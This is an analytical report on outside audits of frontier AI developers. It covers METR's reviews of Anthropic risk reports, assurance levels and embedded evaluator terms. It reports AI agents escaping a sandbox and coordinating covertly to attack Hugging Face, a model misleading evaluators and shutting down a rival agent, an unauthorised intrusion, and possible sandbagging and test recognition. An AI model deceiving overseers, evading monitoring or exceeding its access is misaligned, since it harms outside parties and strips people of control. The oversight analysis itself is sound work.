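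The arithmetic assumes that the components are independent and that the argument fails if any one of them does. A developer might do better with two separate arguments for the same claim. If each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, both would be wrong only 1 per cent of the time. As with several auditors, though, a second argument helps less if it shares a weakness with the first, such as assuming that the model doesn't notice it is being tested.

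Someone also has to supply the 99.3 per cent figure. Engineers often use the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts so that outsiders, such as auditors, could more easily reproduce and inspect the estimates. However, a panel of models with similar training could make the same mistake every time.

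A developer can also raise its confidence by claiming less. It may have little confidence that a model poses no cyber risk, but much more that the chance of damage above a given multibillion-dollar threshold is under 1 per cent. A figure such as "95 per cent confident" is therefore useless without the exact claim. AI safety cases have no standard for how much confidence is enough, unlike aircraft software, so developers decide for themselves. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby have argued in later work that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement. Barrett and colleagues still found estimating confidence worthwhile because it can improve the safety case. An auditor might also use the estimate to find which doubts matter most, and leave the final percentage out of the verdict.

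### How far an audit goes

Two auditors can both report "no significant problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Typical length | Typical access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions of a model; some internal documents; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
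| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; interviews across several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant records and staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
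| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and thought it could be ready by mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible and suggested early and late 2027 as possible dates if serious investment began soon, but called both uncertain. They roughly estimated costs from $300,000 for a small AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year at the highest level.

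An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust and usually examines one system. The experimental models behind the attack on Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's test environment, so an AAL-1 audit of a model on sale to the public would probably not have covered them. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake readers make when they take an accurate report that the flagship product is under control to be true of the whole company.

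Charnock and colleagues also propose numbered levels, AL1 to AL3, but these describe only what an evaluator is allowed to see when testing a particular model for dangerous abilities. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance, because an evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and know nothing about the company's others. The two groups also define "black-box" access differently. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next word, in the black-box access of AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box.

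Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in ability. AL3 might suit a dramatic advance or a case where the decision to release depends on the results. That last condition would cover most tests in a safety case, so few developers could justify stopping at AL1. Evaluators also need enough time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Two evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week.

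Developers have some reason to be wary of audits. Homewood and colleagues recount how an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the cloud storage of the bank Capital One. They think monitoring access and dividing duties can reduce this risk, and that a review may also expose weaknesses the company can then fix.

### Misleading tests and expiring conclusions

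Even with generous access, tests can't perfectly predict how people will use a model or how it will behave. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that simulated attacks can't reproduce every real situation, and that the most dangerous methods may be discovered only after release, when far more people are trying. It also reports that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful abilities accessible, though it gives no figures. Charnock and colleagues cite 2025 research on developers who publish only results obtained with safeguards on, which makes a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents escaped OpenAI's sandbox, is more concrete evidence of the limits of testing.

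A model that recognises tests is a worse problem for an auditor, because rerunning a test will only reproduce the developer's misleading result. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected awareness that it was being evaluated. Full transcripts and the model's written reasoning would help evaluators judge whether it was. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at AAL-2 to use some access to the model's internals to look for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms. These methods may detect sandbagging, but finding no sign of it doesn't prove that the model would behave the same way in use.

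A correct conclusion can also go out of date. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* lists the assumption that systems stay the same throughout their lives as one reason safety efforts are often not cost-effective, and AI systems change much faster than most. A developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or rewriting its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". If the developer in the example adds a tool that lets the model work unattended for a day, the 300 old runs no longer support the developer's claim.

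More thorough testing takes longer, which can make it less likely that evaluators test the version that is released. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model so much during 20 business days of outside evaluation that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators saw.

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and type of use it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of these changes materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically in between. Aviation has similar rules, under which an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. For AI, nobody has yet agreed how large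 a change must be to require another review. The developer will usually know about a change first, so under a loose rule it could keep using a certificate for a system that the auditor has never tested.

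## What have outside reviewers of AI developers' safety cases found?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, according to METR's list of its work. In each, it agreed that the risk was low or very low but disputed some of the reasoning behind that conclusion. In the same period, it assessed four companies together and sent a small team to OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. This record comes from one nonprofit and mostly concerns one developer, so it is weak evidence of what other auditors would find at other developers.

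### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as practice for requirements that its own safety policy might later impose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developer's wishes, and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't dependably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. It also examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model corrupting its successors' training data, and argued that each added little risk.

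METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on the same day, 28 October. For the review, METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an Anthropic team that stress-tests such arguments, and the evidence Anthropic used to conclude that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on, and asked staff further questions in writing and on calls, including whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic answered the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

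METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning as they work, and Anthropic thought that if a model were planning something complex, the plan would show up there. METR replied that Anthropic hadn't said how complex a task had to be for this to hold, and that a model might act on a bad goal by something like instinct, without writing it out. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities and METR's experience with earlier models.

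Some smaller disagreements were about what counts as evidence. Anthropic had cited the ease with which users could trick Opus 4 as a sign of its limited ability, and METR thought this was barely evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since Anthropic would then use it less. METR countered that the model might still want to hide its abilities until a better opportunity came along.

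METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem makes a claim meaningfully more uncertain but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion, while a critical one probably would. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. Anthropic then revised its report, and the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant problems, some of them new. The revisions improved the report, but readers never saw the version that METR first criticised, so they can't judge how much the review improved it.

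### The Opus 4.6 report and its redactions

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, and again put the risk at "very low but not negligible". METR received one version on 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March, and published reviews of both on 12 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report's content to match the March version.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again draws on the unredacted text and a draft of the internal critique. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but had two major objections to the case for it.

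METR objected that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals largely by putting Opus 4.6 in artificial scenarios, without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

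METR also objected that Anthropic had offered very limited evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

METR also judged what Anthropic had removed from the public report, using the same four criteria as in the pilot:

- **Scope:** how much did the company remove, and what sort of material was it?
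- **Justification:** are the company's public reasons for the removals good ones?
- **Balance:** do the removals strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing?
- **Materiality:** does any of the removed material bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic made five redactions and labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR thought one of these four contained no intellectual property, but agreed with Anthropic's description of it as commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security as a reason. METR thought publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. The redacted material did not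 greatly influence METR's conclusions.

These criteria apply only to material that was originally in the report. Anthropic also told METR things privately, and METR did not assess whether they belonged in the public version. For example, the report cited an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. METR's public review disclosed the problems, which Anthropic's report had left out.

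A developer's private answers could also make a review milder. METR was unsure whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, and it first graded this problem as significant. Anthropic then gave it more detail about an automated scan of those tasks. The scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of them, but a basic human review had found that these didn't seem more worrying than the rest. METR lowered the problem to minor. That may well have been right, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

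### A survey of sixteen employees

METR was much more critical of a different argument about the same model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. The worry is that AI that can do scientists' work could speed up dangerous research, including research into more powerful AI.

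Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, which it treated as an early indicator for other fields. Most of its autonomy tests were no longer useful because its models scored too highly on them. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

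In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One reason was that the lowest answer available to the 16 employees surveyed was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The result would have been the same whether they all thought the chance was 40 per cent or zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

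The survey may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. They read in its opening line that it was a main input to deciding whether the model belonged in a higher risk tier, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people nevertheless gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Even without pressure, following up only on worrying answers can correct mistakes in only one direction. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

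METR found gaps in the logic too. Anthropic had not explicitly argued for treating AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology. It had also set its threshold at full automation, but progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the overall direction while AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had evidence beyond Anthropic's report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been publicly available for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report. An auditor working before release would not have had evidence from public use.

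METR finished two versions of this review on 27 April and published them on 8 May. The original covers Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the updated version assumes corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after a follow-up. In the original, METR treats this as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated version drops this criticism, along with a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements. METR's other criticisms are the same in both versions, as is its verdict that the report doesn't support its conclusion.

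The expected corrections would make Anthropic's account of the survey accurate but would not improve the survey itself. Publishing both versions at least lets readers see what the review changed, which they could not do with the pilot. METR advised readers to start with the original version.

The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company first had models of that class in February. So METR spent March and April checking a claim about a model that was no longer Anthropic's most capable.

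### The August 2026 risk report

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, an article on the Japanese trade site ITmedia. Anthropic's new report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company was using internally. In controlled tests Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down a rival agent.

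The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little harm in expectation, and that severe misalignment it did not know about was very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour. Anthropic relied partly on safeguards to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appeared only in some contexts. It listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which had been one of METR's main objections in March. METR may have influenced Anthropic on this point, although Anthropic had other reasons to worry about it.

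METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". According to thezvi's summary, they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made small changes but kept its conclusions.

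METR had less information for this review than in March, when Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, even though the new models were more capable and Anthropic now rated the risk higher. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators that autumn, and they expected later reviews to have different terms.

On 5 November METR published a review of another part of the same report, on automated R&D. Anthropic had given METR far more access for this review, which produced the clearest disagreement of the five. Anthropic had said in August that its models had not reached its threshold for speeding up AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.)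 By the time it reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so "plausible" seems about right. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

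METR warned in the spring that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, and six months later it found something close to that.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders could not easily judge who was right. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

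### Four companies together

All five reviews started from an argument that Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR instead chose the question itself and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a group could withstand attempts to stop it.

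Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months.

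This assessment covered companies as a whole, including their unreleased models, so it avoided one weakness of reviewing a single product. The companies also had no right to approve the final text. But METR openly acknowledged other concessions, including that any company could withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. The four named companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether another company started and dropped out.

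METR also admitted that it needed good working relationships with the companies and that this had affected its judgement calls. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented on METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stood by its conclusions and asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose in future. Its candour counts in its favour, but someone choosing between two AI companies would want the comparison that METR avoided.

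### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR researchers and a third from Redwood Research, working under contract for METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their attempt to understand independently what the agents had done and why. The agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI and stated that OpenAI had made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond any noted in the text.

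The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. METR excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The narrow scope was reasonable for three people with six days, and METR called the work "brief" and said what it had left out. But the excluded matters are the ones a safety case would depend on. The California attorney general's lawsuit, for example, relies partly on warning signs from the weeks before the attack. METR's findings can help explain how the agents behaved, but they can't establish whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming or whether its repairs are good enough.

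Cotra, one of the METR researchers, is married to Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board by November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine mentions the marriage to show how small the world of AI safety is. Nothing suggests that the marriage affected the findings.

### Did the disagreements change anything?

METR can disagree with a developer in public. Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its February report, but it let METR publish the finding that the report's evidence was inadequate. The public still can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher review.

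METR's agreement on the level of risk is harder to interpret. A reviewer strict enough to reject one conclusion in five would still accept five in a row about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and these five reviews overlap so much that they amount to fewer than five separate tests. METR's five agreements therefore don't show whether it is a strict reviewer or one that never says no. Its statement that it would probably have rejected the February conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone is a better sign of independence, because it shows what would have changed METR's mind.

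METR's objections led Anthropic to revise documents more than to change decisions. Anthropic rewrote parts of the pilot report and added some detail about how its models differed, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. None of the five reviews could have stopped Anthropic from deploying a model, because each covered models it was already selling or using internally. When Anthropic raised its risk rating in August, ITmedia attributed the change to the models' own behaviour in tests. The November disagreement could matter more, because the threshold comes with commitments on security and monitoring. McCandlish promised new steps in both areas, but he had invited METR in because he already expected progress to accelerate.

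### Did any review foresee the summer's incidents?

No review predicted that models under test would break into outside companies. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed eight routes to catastrophe, including a model copying itself out of Anthropic and operating on its own, and a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. None involved a model breaking into an unrelated business because someone had set up a test incorrectly. METR agreed that low risk on all eight routes meant low risk of sabotage overall. The summer's incidents were not catastrophes, so they don't refute that, but they show that a developer and its reviewer can work through the same list and overlook the same kind of accident.

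METR's more general warnings were better. In March it suspected that Anthropic had missed some misbehaviour and that other experiments had undetected flaws. The *Frontier Risk Report* came closest, warning that agents inside AI companies could plausibly act together without permission. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) links to that assessment, so the warning was public before hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had taken part in the exercise, but the warning covered four companies at once and did not identify which of OpenAI's test environments would fail. It doesn't seem to have prompted a repair that would have prevented the attack.

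One incident also undermines some of the evidence METR had used. In its March review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's statement about public use was still true, because the incident happened before release, but the late discovery shows that the absence of known incidents is weak evidence when the developer hasn't yet looked for them.

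Anthropic discovered the January intrusion because of an outside review. In July, it had searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three intrusions. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which included the January intrusion. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

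## How much are outside evaluators allowed to see and publish?

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and, in some arrangements, its staff. Anthropic lets six METR researchers see roughly what its own risk assessors see, and the researchers can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI has given four organisations narrower tasks and more restricted contact with its employees. Both companies can remove confidential material from reports before publication.

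### From promises to terms

In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

In private talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October, according to two unnamed people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

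The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such bar evidently doesn't apply to whole organisations. The fear has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and in May tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

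### The terms side by side

Of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms. The table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Apollo's announcement as quoted by thezvi, and The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*.

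| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Systems and documents | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; part of the source code |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free contact only with employees OpenAI has approved |
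| Company approval of findings | Not required | Not required, but OpenAI can ask for redactions first |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrowly defined categories; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

News reports differ on one of Anthropic's terms. According to CNA, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, lists the same three as categories that Anthropic can redact. Both may be true, but the difference matters because METR can take into account a document it can't quote, while it may never learn what was in one it couldn't open.

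No other evaluator has METR's level of access at Anthropic. The company is also developing a middle tier, whose evaluators will see less but can still publish without approval, and a bottom tier for narrow investigations, whose evaluators need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Requiring approval may prevent mistakes, but a company can correct mistakes without the power to block a report. A favourable review by SecureBio would be weaker evidence than the same review by METR, because readers couldn't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one. Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more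 access afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to soften its criticism.

### Four assignments at OpenAI

Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion. It will test four claims: that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could be a step in a safety case, so Apollo's work is fairly close to an audit of one. Apollo has promised to report the questions it couldn't assess.

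METR will study misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample copies of the model saved at different stages, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and records from the systems that monitor it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader study. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also covers a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. A good result for one run would be little evidence about the rest of the company. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring but have not yet agreed on its scope.

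Transluce, another research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It will see safety case documents, and its assignment is the closest of the four to an adequacy review. But according to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work isn't an audit, though it may well make OpenAI's models safer.

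He also pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which California accuses it of breaking.

### What redaction can hide

Anthropic's embedded programme is separate from METR's November assessment of how fast AI is accelerating the company's research. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so most of the key evidence is missing from it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

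METR added that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This makes the redactions more harmful, because another expert might have read the same evidence differently. The redactions also prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

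Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because if rapid progress is dangerous, an auditor who publishes how to achieve it adds to the danger. But the same redaction protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

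Under the embedded programme, Anthropic can redact only material in defined categories. It isn't clear whether a roadmap for faster progress would fall into one of them. METR can publicly object to redactions it thinks are unjustified, which should discourage Anthropic from redacting too freely. Readers who can't see the redacted passage would still have to decide whether to believe Anthropic or METR.

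The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, had already argued that so much talk of auditing was premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor can cleanly confirm or refute. She thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. A financial auditor can keep a client's ledgers private because other accountants know roughly how auditors test them, but an AI evaluator has to exercise far more judgement, so readers need to see more of the evidence.

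### Who can talk to the evaluators?

OpenAI restricts what Apollo can do with information from OpenAI employees. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes, but Apollo may have to reveal what it has heard to ask for confirmation.

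If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. So that employee can't confidentially tell Apollo about a problem that managers are hiding.

OpenAI's employees had a recent reason to be careful. About six weeks before the programme was announced, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking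 to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang didn't describe her own dismissal in those terms, but warned that colleagues who worked closely with outside groups could be dismissed next.

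OpenAI said instead that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company was no more specific than that. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI had also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

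The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. But other employees don't know who is right either, so the safest course for anyone who gets an evaluator's question is to say as little as possible. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. An approved list partly does this, since the people on it at least know they are allowed to talk.

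### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back.

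Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of an assessor's team. It can also withhold information from Apollo because sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, as the article disclosed.)

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

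On the published terms, the critics are right that OpenAI isn't giving outside evaluators employee-like access. An ordinary employee can read the company's internal chat and ask a colleague an awkward question without telling management first. Some of the access is still substantial, since METR couldn't judge a training run without the saved models and records it will receive. OpenAI is also right that there are no agreed standards.

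### The comparison with bank examiners

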